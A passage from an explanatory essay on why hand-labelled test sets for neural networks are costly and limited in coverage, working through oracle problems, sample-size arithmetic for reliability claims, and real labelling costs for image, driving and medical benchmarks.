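# Limits of manual test-case design for deep neural networks

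## What a test case for a neural network is, and the two complaints about making it by hand

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Companies use them to recognise objects in photographs, steer cars, flag malicious software and answer questions in text. To find out whether a network works, engineers run it on an input and compare its output with the correct answer. Manual test-case design is the work people do, for many of these tasks, to collect or invent the inputs and supply the correct answers.

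In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues made two complaints about creating test cases by hand. Obtaining the correct answers takes too much work, and the resulting tests cover too little of what a network has learned. Either complaint could hold without the other, since the first concerns the answers and the second concerns the inputs.

### What a deep neural network computes

A network consists of layers of small computing units, or neurons. The first layer holds the input as a list of numbers and the last layer holds the result. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the teaching text of an international body that certifies software testers, describes what happens in between. Each neuron multiplies every value it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear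 formula, the activation function. In symbols, a neuron with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ produces

*a* = φ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is the bias and φ is the activation function. During training, developers run examples with known answers through the network, measure how far its output lies from each answer, and adjust the weights and biases to shrink the gap. Nobody writes the resulting rules. According to Pei and colleagues, they remain mostly unknown even to the developers.

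*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses a small network to classify images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each greyscale image measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network has two layers of four neurons each, followed by ten outputs that represent the probabilities that the image shows each digit from 0 to 9. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, even this network has 3,192 weights. Networks in commercial use have millions or billions.

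Engineers call such inputs high-dimensional. Each of the 784 numbers can vary independently, so an image is a single point in a space with 784 axes. A colour photograph needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels (Spence, 2025, *Image classification*), or 150,528 numbers per image.

### Test cases and oracles

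A test case is an input paired with an expected output, which is the output a correct system should give for that input. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes test cases this way, though usage is looser in the wider field. *A Structured Approach to Test Case Definition with an Exemplary Illustration* (2025) cites a review in which only 38 of 267 papers on software testing defined the term formally. The expected output may be a label such as "cat" for a photograph, a steering angle or an outline around each pedestrian for a road scene, or a grade against written criteria for a long text.

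In testing, an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct, such as a person, a rule or another model. Finding one was difficult long before deep learning. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to 1978 and point out that decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically had done nothing to settle how to check the outputs. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, a human tester has to judge whether the output is correct.

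A program that computes square roots has an easy oracle, because squaring its output should give back the input, within rounding error. Given 49, for example, it should return 7, and 7 squared is 49. This one-line check works for any number, including those no tester has looked at. The program also has a stated limit on what it accepts. Riccio and Tonella (2022) observe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that it should raise an error when given a negative number.

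An animal classifier has no document specifying which arrangements of pixels make a dog. ISTQB notes that the requirements for such systems often begin as vague goals, and the training data implicitly supplies the rest. The classifier also accepts any array of numbers of the right size. In Riccio and Tonella's example, it labels a picture of a car as an animal and raises no error.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states the difficulty formally. Let *O*(*x*) be the correct output for an input *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the label the network predicts. A test case fails when *f*(*x*) ≠ *O*(*x*). But if anyone could write *O* as a program, there would be no reason to train *f* to approximate it. Testers also cannot label every possible input by hand, because the number of allowable inputs is practically close to infinite, as *Testing Deep Learning Models*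 (2022) notes. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2020) call this difficulty, known as the oracle problem, the main challenge in testing AI-based systems, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists it among the major limits of traditional testing methods.

The complaints about manual work apply to tasks where the network's output can't be checked automatically. But when a network writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can serve as the oracle, much as squaring does for the square root.

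### Three ways of making test cases by hand

The most common practice is to collect examples, ask people to label them, and set some aside before training as a held-out test set, so that the network never learns from them. The network's accuracy is the share of these it gets right, and a team may require, say, 95 per cent before release. Pei and colleagues describe the standard approach as gathering and manually labelling as much real-world data as possible. Often the team divides one dataset at random, so the test set resembles the training set and also contains few examples of situations that are rare in training.

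Testers can also look for difficult cases. For example, photographs of house numbers sometimes include part of a neighbouring digit, and a tester could pick those out and label them as a separate set. For a driving system, the tester might choose recordings made in snow or at dusk. This raises the share of hard inputs, but somebody must still have recorded the situation, and the tester must recognise that it is worth including.

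A tester who suspects a particular weakness can write inputs that target it. To check whether a program that rates restaurant reviews handles negation, the tester might write "the food was not bad" with "not negative" as the expected output. For systems that generate text, much of this work is called red teaming. ISTQB describes testers who hold conversations of perhaps 15 to 20 turns with a system and try to get harmful answers, either freely or from a checklist. They then turn the failures they find into datasets. The expected output in such a test is usually a criterion, such as declining to give dangerous instructions, and someone has to judge whether the reply meets it. Hand-written cases can cover situations absent from any recorded data, if someone thinks of them.

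### The two complaints in *DeepXplore*

Pei and colleagues argue in section 2.3 of the paper that existing techniques require "prohibitively expensive human effort" to provide correct labels or actions, and that even experts struggle to work through a large dataset efficiently when the inputs are complex. Their example is a network that detects malicious executable files, or program files. A security professional will have trouble telling whether a program file is harmful without running it. Running it safely requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no damage, and the analyst has to monitor what the program does there. This adds a heavy computing load to every label and makes it hard to label large numbers of files.

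The malware case illustrates slow labelling well but is probably not typical, since most adults can label a photograph of a cat at a glance. The sandbox does help the analyst reach an answer, so the example supports a claim about expense and scale, not one about impossibility. Pei and colleagues do not say how much money or time they mean by "prohibitively". Anyone who has trained a network on labelled examples already has a way to get many labels, and keeping some of them for testing adds little expense. The complaint is stronger for inputs outside that labelled set, such as rare situations, artificially generated images, or data that arrive after the system has gone into use.

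Pei and colleagues' second complaint is low coverage. They say that no existing scheme even tries to cover the different rules a network has learned, and that a randomly chosen test set may exercise only a small subset of them. They compare this to testing ordinary software. If a program has a fault that appears only when the input equals one particular value, a tester who picks values at random will almost certainly miss it. Similarly, suppose a network sorts pictures into cars and faces, and has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. A photograph of a clown might activate both, and the network might classify it as a car. A test set with no red noses would not reveal this error.

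The analogy is weaker than it looks because a tester can count an ordinary program's statements and branches, but nobody has a list of a network's rules. Pei and colleagues therefore propose measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Treating an activated neuron as a tested rule is an assumption that needs its own evidence. ISTQB, which teaches the measure, warns that structural coverage alone does not guarantee that a network will handle real-world variation.

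The DeepXplore program, which the paper presents as a remedy, alters existing inputs to raise neuron coverage and to make several similar networks disagree. Looking for disagreement is a form of differential testing, which runs several systems on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error. No human has to label the input at that step, but the method misses a mistake that all the networks make, because then they agree. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports this problem and also reports that the method flags inputs that a network had handled correctly.

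### Misbehaviour and invalid input

A misbehaviour is a wrong output on a valid input. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that human experts recognise as part of the system's domain, so that a person can confidently assign it a label from that domain. A photograph of a car is invalid for an animal classifier because no animal label would be correct, so the network's output cannot show how well it recognises animals. A valid input need not look realistic, since a digitally altered picture of a dog may look unnatural and still be easy to recognise.

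The distinction matters most for test input generators, programs that make new test inputs automatically. Many of them start from an existing input with a known label, the seed input, and change it a little. They then assume label preservation: that the changed input still has the seed's expected output. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) turns the assumption into a rule about distance. A new input *x*′ passes if the network gives it the same label as some correctly labelled input *x* that is close enough, where "close enough" means

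‖*x* − *x*′‖ₚ ≤ *b*.

The left-hand side measures how much the numbers in the two inputs differ, and the tester chooses the bound *b* for each problem. According to the paper, closeness should ideally follow human perception, which the formula only approximates. A small *b* keeps the seed's label correct but limits testing to near-copies of the seed. If *b* is large, the altered picture may show something else and no longer fit the label.

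Suppose a generator starts from a handwritten 5 and produces three new images:

| What the new image shows | Expected output | Network's output | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 on a lighter background | 5 | 3 | Misbehaviour |
| Strokes that now form a 6 | 6 | 6 | No error; the seed's label no longer applies |
| Grey noise | None | 8 | Invalid input |

A generator that relies on the seed's label would report all three as errors, but only the first is an error. A person can sort them by looking at each image. A validator, a program that judges whether a generated input is valid, can do part of this sorting. It would remove the noise but not the 6, which is a valid digit.

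Confirming that a network has misbehaved does not identify the cause. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that the fault may lie in the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework.

### What evidence can test each complaint

The complaint about expense is the easier one to check, because people who commission labels keep records. The cost of an expected output can be worked out from prices, hours per item and the number of people who must look at each input. These figures need to come from several tasks, since labelling a digit and labelling an executable file are very different jobs. Error rates matter too, because a cheap label that is often wrong may need to be checked by a second and a third person. The number of labels that testing requires also matters, because a team has a labelling budget, which is the number of test inputs for which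 it can pay people to supply expected outputs. If experiments show that a few hundred well-chosen inputs measure accuracy about as well as many thousands, the expense is less of an obstacle than Pei and colleagues suggest.

The number of possible inputs does little on its own to support the complaint about coverage. Riccio and Tonella point out that the images meaningful for a given task occupy only a tiny portion of the space of pixel values, so a test set can miss nearly all of that space without missing any meaningful image. Controlled experiments are more informative because researchers can take a network that performs well on its held-out set, test it with new inputs, and count the misbehaviours that the old set did not reveal. Neuron coverage figures are relevant only if tests with higher coverage also find more faults. Failures in deployed systems involve real inputs, but they rarely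 show how common the problem is, and they are evidence against the earlier tests only where there is some record of what the developers had tried.

Most of this evidence also depends on human judgement. Before a newly found error counts as a misbehaviour, someone has to establish that the input is valid and what the right answer would have been. Studies of coverage therefore require the same kind of labelling work as the tests they examine, and a study that skips this check may be counting invalid inputs, or inputs whose correct label has changed, as faults.

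## What counting and probability say about hand-made test sets

### The number of possible inputs

Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has one of 256 levels of grey, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of that size, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Any test set that people could label would contain only a negligible share of them.

The number of possible images proves little by itself, since almost all of them are noise and the meaningful ones are mostly near-copies of one another. For example, leaving each pixel of a handwritten 5 alone or shifting it by one grey level gives at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10²³⁶, that all look like the same 5 to a person. The same label applies to all of them, though a network may respond differently to some.

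Ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers accepts about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs, but programmers test it on only a handful because anyone who reads the code can see that it handles nearly all pairs the same way. Nobody can read a network's weights like this, so testers have to sample. They can use a sample to estimate how often the network is wrong on the kind of input it will receive in use, without knowing how many inputs are possible.

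### How many correct outputs a reliability claim takes

Suppose a network is wrong on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws *n* of those inputs at random. The network gets any one of them right with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs a sample so large that a network with a failure rate of *p* would get through it without error at most 5 per cent of the time:

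(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The table assumes that a person needs 30 seconds to supply each expected output, a round figure for illustration. Measured times differ widely between tasks.

| Failure rate to rule out | Correct outputs needed, with no errors | Labelling time at 30 seconds each |
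|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 2,500 hours |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95 per cent figure describes the test. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run without failures would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. The figure is easily misread as a 95 per cent chance that the network is as good as claimed.

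A tester who sees one failure needs about 47,000 inputs in total, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Estimating a failure rate takes more labels than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent of its value, at the same confidence, the tester must see about 96 failures. That takes about 9,600 labels, or 80 hours, for a network that fails once in 100 inputs, and about 960,000 labels, or 8,000 hours, for one that fails once in 10,000.

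Whether labelling is "prohibitively expensive" depends largely on the claim the labels have to support. A team can check in an afternoon whether its classifier is right 99 per cent of the time. Showing that failures are very rare takes much longer, and it gets harder as the network improves because there are fewer failures to count.

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary test set can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 inputs. The probability that a random set of 10,000 inputs contains no instance of it is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. A service that handles a million inputs a day would fail this way about ten times daily. Even if the test set included one instance, measured accuracy would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and testers would have little reason to examine that error more closely than the others.

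### When the right answer is hard to establish

These calculations assume that someone can tell which outputs are correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle or if its correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. A digit classifier is testable in this sense, since almost anyone can read a digit.

It can be hard to tell whether a driving system acted correctly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct from the recorded data what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on the simulation they use.

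The practical difficulty of testing depends on how many answers the tester needs. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to judge an executable file, 30 files take ten hours. The 30,000 files needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A malware detector could therefore be testable for a weak claim but non-testable for a strong one. This is a more precise version of Pei and colleagues' complaint about labelling.

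Software researchers have mostly worked on problems where people can avoid this labour. Barr and colleagues' 2015 survey covers 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles based on a formal specification, 245 concerned oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 concerned obvious signs of failure, such as a crash. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle is available. A network that reads a 5 as a 3 does not crash and has no formal specification, so derived oracles, such as differential testing, offer the most to someone testing a network.

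Barr and colleagues also separate the amount a person has to check from the time each check takes. Programs that generate test inputs can make each check slower. Arbitrary inputs are harder to understand than recognisable data, because the tester has to work out what situation the input represents before judging the output. If the average time rises from 30 seconds to a minute, the 250 hours in the table become 500. The survey suggests making generated inputs look more familiar. Afshan and colleagues used a language model to make generated strings of text more readable, and people then judged them faster and more accurately.

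### Self-driving cars and the 275 million miles

Road testing shows how many trials the zero-failure rule requires even when failures are easy to identify, since a fatal crash needs no labeller. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether developers could demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them, and treated each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 0.0000000109, and the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

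Other questions about the death rate take even more driving to answer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent. If the cars really were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this at 95 per cent confidence. More frequent events are much easier to test. Showing that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, and for reported crashes the figure is 1.6 million. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries before cars go on sale, and that developers also need other methods.

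The number of years depends heavily on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) accepts the 8.8 billion miles but calls the accompanying 400 years "just silly". He points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months. This is a fair objection to the number of years but less so to the conclusion, because a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is much closer to a product in use than to a test before release, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

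### Independence, stable use and earlier evidence

The rule depends on independent trials. Successive decisions by a driving system are usually related, so Salako and Muhammad describe the assumption as "only approximate, at best". For example, at ten frames per second, 30,000 frames amount to 50 minutes of video. If the scene changes every ten seconds, and the network either handles a whole scene or fails throughout it, the tester has effectively observed only 300 trials. These support a claim of 1 failure in 100 scenes, much weaker than 1 in 10,000 frames. Labelling all 30,000 frames would take 100 times as much work as labelling one frame per scene and would add almost no evidence. A test set of unrelated photographs is closer to meeting the assumption, unless many of them come from the same few cameras or places.

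The inputs must also come from the same mix that the network will receive in use, and the network must stay the same. Zhao and colleagues give thoroughly retraining a component and moving to another country as examples of changes that could alter a car's failure rate. Strictly speaking, the 30,000 correct outputs are evidence only about one version of the network under one pattern of use. A team that retrains every month can rerun its old test set without paying for new labels, but if its developers have been fixing the errors that the set revealed, the set no longer works as a random sample. If the world has changed, the old inputs no longer represent those the network will receive, however many there are.

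Failure records can also omit the most important detail, the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor that contains two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", it would not show how many dangers the monitor had missed. They find that assessments based on such coarse data may be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to be cautious. Wrong labels also distort the count. If one expected output in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect network would appear to fail about 30 of 30,000 tests.

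These problems mostly make a clean test result look stronger than it is. Ignoring earlier evidence has the opposite effect, and Zhao and colleagues criticise Kalra and Paddock's calculation on this ground. An assessor using their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts with a limited belief that she can defend, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering target ε. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and she uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After *n* trials without failure, and with ε below *p*, her confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

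θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

where θ is her confidence before testing that the system meets the target. Take *p* as 1 in 10,000 and ε as 1 in 100,000. If θ is 0.8, she reaches 95 per cent after about 17,300 correct outputs. If θ is only 0.5, she needs about 32,700, slightly more than under the zero-failure rule, though the two kinds of confidence do not mean the same thing.

The reduction in testing is therefore only as reliable as the earlier evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence in a car could come from simple safety subsystems, like one that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional methods. An image classifier on its own has no such subsystem.

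Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote that paper, still defends the simpler calculation in the mailing-list discussion. He agrees that its assumptions of an unchanging car and unchanging use are normally wrong, but argues that they describe the best possible conditions for the evidence, so a safety claim that fails even under them is certainly too optimistic. It seems right to treat the 3/*p* rule as a minimum in the same way when testing is the only evidence. A team with fewer correct outputs than the rule requires cannot rest its claim on the test set alone.

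### Rare combinations of features

Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car. The clown combines features that are common separately but rare together. Suppose half of the network's pictures show a nose, one in 100 has a large patch of red, and one in 100,000 has a red nose. A random test set of 10,000 pictures would include about 5,000 noses and 100 patches of red, giving the tester good evidence about each. If the two features were unrelated, about 50 pictures would show both. But most of the red belongs to cars, so red noses are rarer, and the set has a 90 per cent chance of including none.

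How much such a fault matters depends on how the network is used. If a network gets pictures of clowns wrong but sees only one in every 100,000 pictures, the fault adds one mistake per 100,000, and its owners may not care. The same fault would make a system for sorting circus photographs unusable, because clowns are common in them.

Testers can look for such combinations by listing the factors that vary and the values each can take. For road scenes, the factors might include weather (clear, rain, fog or snow) and lighting (day, dusk, lit street or dark road). Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Labeling one image of every combination would take a person more than 8,700 hours at 30 seconds per image.

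Covering every pair of values takes far fewer scenes. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. A single scene covers 45 of them, because it has a value for every factor. Covering all 720 takes at least 16 scenes, because any two factors have 16 pairs of values and each scene covers only one of them. No more than 102 scenes are needed. A scene with randomly chosen values covers any given pair with probability 1/16, so some scene must cover at least a sixteenth of the pairs still missing. If a tester always adds such a scene, at most 720 × (15/16)ᵗ pairs remain uncovered after *t* scenes, and this falls below one at *t* = 102. Labelling that many scenes takes less than an hour.

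A test set that covers every pair of values will reveal a fault that always occurs when fog and a dark road appear together. It may easily miss a fault that occurs only when a cyclist is also present, because forty scenes contain at most 4,800 of the 7,680 combinations of three values.

A network that handles one foggy road at night may fail on the next, because "fog" covers countless different images. Ordinary software rarely has this problem, since a program setting is either on or off. The zero-failure rule therefore applies within each pair too, and the tester needs about 300 images of a pair to show that the network fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of them. Doing this for all 720 pairs takes at least 4,800 scenes, or 40 hours of labelling. That is still modest, but someone must also find or stage the scenes, and some combinations may be impossible.

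The biggest limitation is that someone has to think of the factors. A tester who had not thought of nose colour would cover every pair on her list without including a clown. Covering all 720 pairs shows how thoroughly she has tested the factors she listed, but not how much she left out.

### When a chosen test beats a random one

In ordinary software, a well-chosen test can find a bug that a very large number of random tests would probably miss. Pei and colleagues compare their network with a faulty program that fails on only one input, 0xdeadbeef, out of about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values. A programmer who reads the code can spot that value immediately. With a network, the tester has to guess where the failures are from knowledge of the task or from earlier errors.

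A tester who correctly guesses where a network fails needs far fewer scenes to find a failure. Suppose a driving network fails in 1 of every 100,000 scenes, and all the failures occur in snow at dusk. If 1 in every 1,000 scenes has these conditions, the network fails in 1 of every 100 such scenes. A tester who labels 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With 300 scenes drawn at random from all driving, her chance is 0.3 per cent, and she would need about 300,000 scenes to raise it to 95 per cent. The guess cuts the number of scenes needed by a factor of 1,000 because the failure rate in snow at dusk is 1,000 times the overall rate. If she had tested scenes of heavy rain instead, she would have found no failures.

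A hand-picked test is more likely than a random one to find a failure when the tester knows something about where failures are more frequent than average. Without that knowledge, she does no better on average than random selection, and she may do worse if she keeps choosing situations that the developers also thought of and trained for.

Random sampling from actual use gives a direct estimate of how often the network will fail, which hand-picked tests cannot do. If the network fails on three of 300 hand-picked scenes of snow at dusk, the tester cannot estimate the overall failure rate without also knowing how common such scenes are and how often the network fails elsewhere. If she knows both, she can multiply each situation's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results. Labelling extra examples of rare situations then makes the estimate more precise where random sampling would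 leave it weakest. But the shares have to come from records of actual use, which teams often do not have before release.

### Forecasting failures that the sample does not contain

The calculations so far treat each output as right or wrong. Language models allow a finer measure, because the same query can produce a different reply each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that a reply shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that produces harmful instructions once in 1,000 replies will probably look safe if a tester tries it once, but its elicitation probability is higher than that of a query that produces them once in a billion. This difference helps predict how bad the worst queries in a much larger collection are likely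 to be.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *q*),

which rises as *q* rises. For many kinds of distribution, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then ln *S*(ψ) is close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, once ψ is large enough. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to the score that only one query in *n* would exceed.

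An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose the fitted line puts the score that one query in 100 exceeds at −2, and the score that one in 1,000 exceeds at −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5:

| Number of queries | Forecast score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
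| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no harmful reply from the worst of them. The forecast would still predict that 100,000 queries would include one that produces a harmful reply about one time in five.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with what the larger sets contained. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of those forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

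A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 per cent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The forecast is still much more informative than the zero-failure rule, by which 900 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 300. The extra information comes from assuming that the straight line continues beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues tested this assumption for collections up to 1,000 times the size of the sample, whereas companies may receive billions of queries. The researchers also assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and they acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it.

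Instead of sampling queries, a tester can search for ones that trigger the behaviour, much as she might choose scenes of snow at dusk. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones by looking at the wrong kind of query.

The method still needs an oracle, and most of these experiments used a very simple one. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which a program can calculate from the model without anyone reading a reply. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword. A person judging those replies, at least a million in total, would have needed more than 8,000 hours at 30 seconds each. For behaviour that no keyword identifies, such as subtly bad medical advice, the forecast would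 need far more human judgement than one would expect from the modest number of queries.

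## What it costs people to supply expected outputs

The calculations above allowed 30 seconds for each expected output, but recorded times range from about one second, for confirming that a photograph shows a cat, to nearly two hours, for judging a piece of professional work. Pei and colleagues' phrase "prohibitively expensive" therefore fits some of these tasks much better than others.

### Naming the object in a photograph

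ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs sorted by what they show, and researchers have long used part of it to train and test image classifiers. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, explained in a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010), that her team planned 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate images each and wanted about three people to check every image. One person checking two images a second would need 600 million seconds to do all of this, or 19 years without a break. In 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and by April 2010 the team had 11 million images. According to slides from ImageNet (2017), 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Hiring so many people got the work done sooner, but people still had to look at every image.

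The team searched the web for a category, and workers clicked on the results that fitted it, so they did not have to name anything themselves. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) describes a repeat of this procedure in December 2021 and gives a full account of the costs. Workers were paid $1.50 for each batch of 480 images. The median batch took nine minutes, which is 1.13 seconds per image and about $10 an hour. With Amazon's 20 per cent fee, having one worker check one image cost just under 0.4 cents.

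Only 26 per cent of the candidate images downloaded for ImageNet's mammal categories showed the right animal, so workers had to look at nearly four images for each one they kept. If three people check every candidate, each usable image takes about 13 seconds of work and costs about 4 cents. With ten people, it takes 43 seconds and costs 14 cents. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which describes the yearly contest based on the collection, reports that workers cast at least ten votes per image on a first batch in each category, then as many as needed on the rest to reach a set level of confidence. At about 4 to 14 cents each, 3,000 photographs, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would cost between $130 and $430, which few companies would find prohibitive.

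The price is this low because the search term already supplies a likely answer. A photograph from a camera in daily use has no search term attached. When the contest's organisers asked two trained annotators to choose from all 1,000 categories, they managed about one image a minute, and identifying a dog's breed could take several minutes. They also needed practice. Even with five guesses per image, the annotator who had practised on 500 images was wrong on 5.1 per cent of the test images, and the other, who had practised on only 100, was wrong on 12 per cent. At a minute per image, an annotator would spend more than eight hours on 500 practice images before starting to supply expected outputs.

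### Outlining every object in a street scene

A driving network must locate objects as well as identify them, so its expected output may be a map that assigns every pixel to a class, such as road, car or person. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report that labelling took more than 1.5 hours per image, including quality control. Their annotators spent over 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, outlining 5,000 street scenes in full detail. The 1,525 images reserved for testing account for about 2,300 of those hours.

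Cordts and colleagues did the detailed outlining in-house and don't report what it cost. At the $10 an hour that the ImageNet workers earned, outlining 3,000 images in this way would cost $45,000, and trained staff presumably cost more. A university group might not be able to afford this, though a car manufacturer could.

Rougher outlines are much quicker to draw. Annotators spent less than seven minutes on each of another 20,000 images, and had only to make sure that no outline contained more than one class. Cordts and colleagues also made rough versions of the detailed images and found that 97 per cent of the roughly labelled pixels had the same class in both versions. But the rough labels covered only about two thirds of the pixels and left out the areas near the edges of objects, so they would be a poor test of whether a network can locate those edges exactly. Cordts and colleagues used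 the rough labels only for training.

For *KITTI-360* (2021), another collection of street scenes, annotators labelled the street in three dimensions instead of drawing on each image. They took three hours to label a stretch of road that appears in about 240 images. That is 45 seconds per image, 120 times faster than the detailed Cityscapes annotation.

For testing, the time saved may be much smaller, because images of one stretch of road are no more independent than successive video frames. At worst, the three hours of labelling produce a single independent trial, while 1.5 hours is enough to label one Cityscapes image from a different place. The true number of independent trials is probably between one and 240, since objects come and go along a stretch of road.

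### Medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests how well language models answer questions about health. The expected output is a list of criteria, which might include telling the user to call an ambulance. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries worked on the project. That is nearly ten criteria per conversation and about 185 per physician.

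These counts do not show how many hours the work took. If a physician took three minutes to write and check each criterion, which is a guess, the whole list would take about 2,400 hours.

Once the criteria exist, GPT-4.1 applies them to each new answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI can therefore pay for the doctors' work once and reuse the criteria to test every later model.

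Doctors also disagree about criteria, and resolving their disagreements takes more doctors. AiNews describes HealthBench Consensus, a stricter version with 3,671 examples, which keeps a criterion only if most of the several physicians who reviewed it thought it suited the conversation. OpenAI published a successor in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of that test, reports that at least three physicians judged every example over three phases, and that the final 525 tasks were selected from 15,079 candidates. OpenAI also collected doctors' answers for comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that these doctors had unlimited time and access to the web, which is a fair way to get good answers but sets no limit on the cost of each one.

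### Judging professional work

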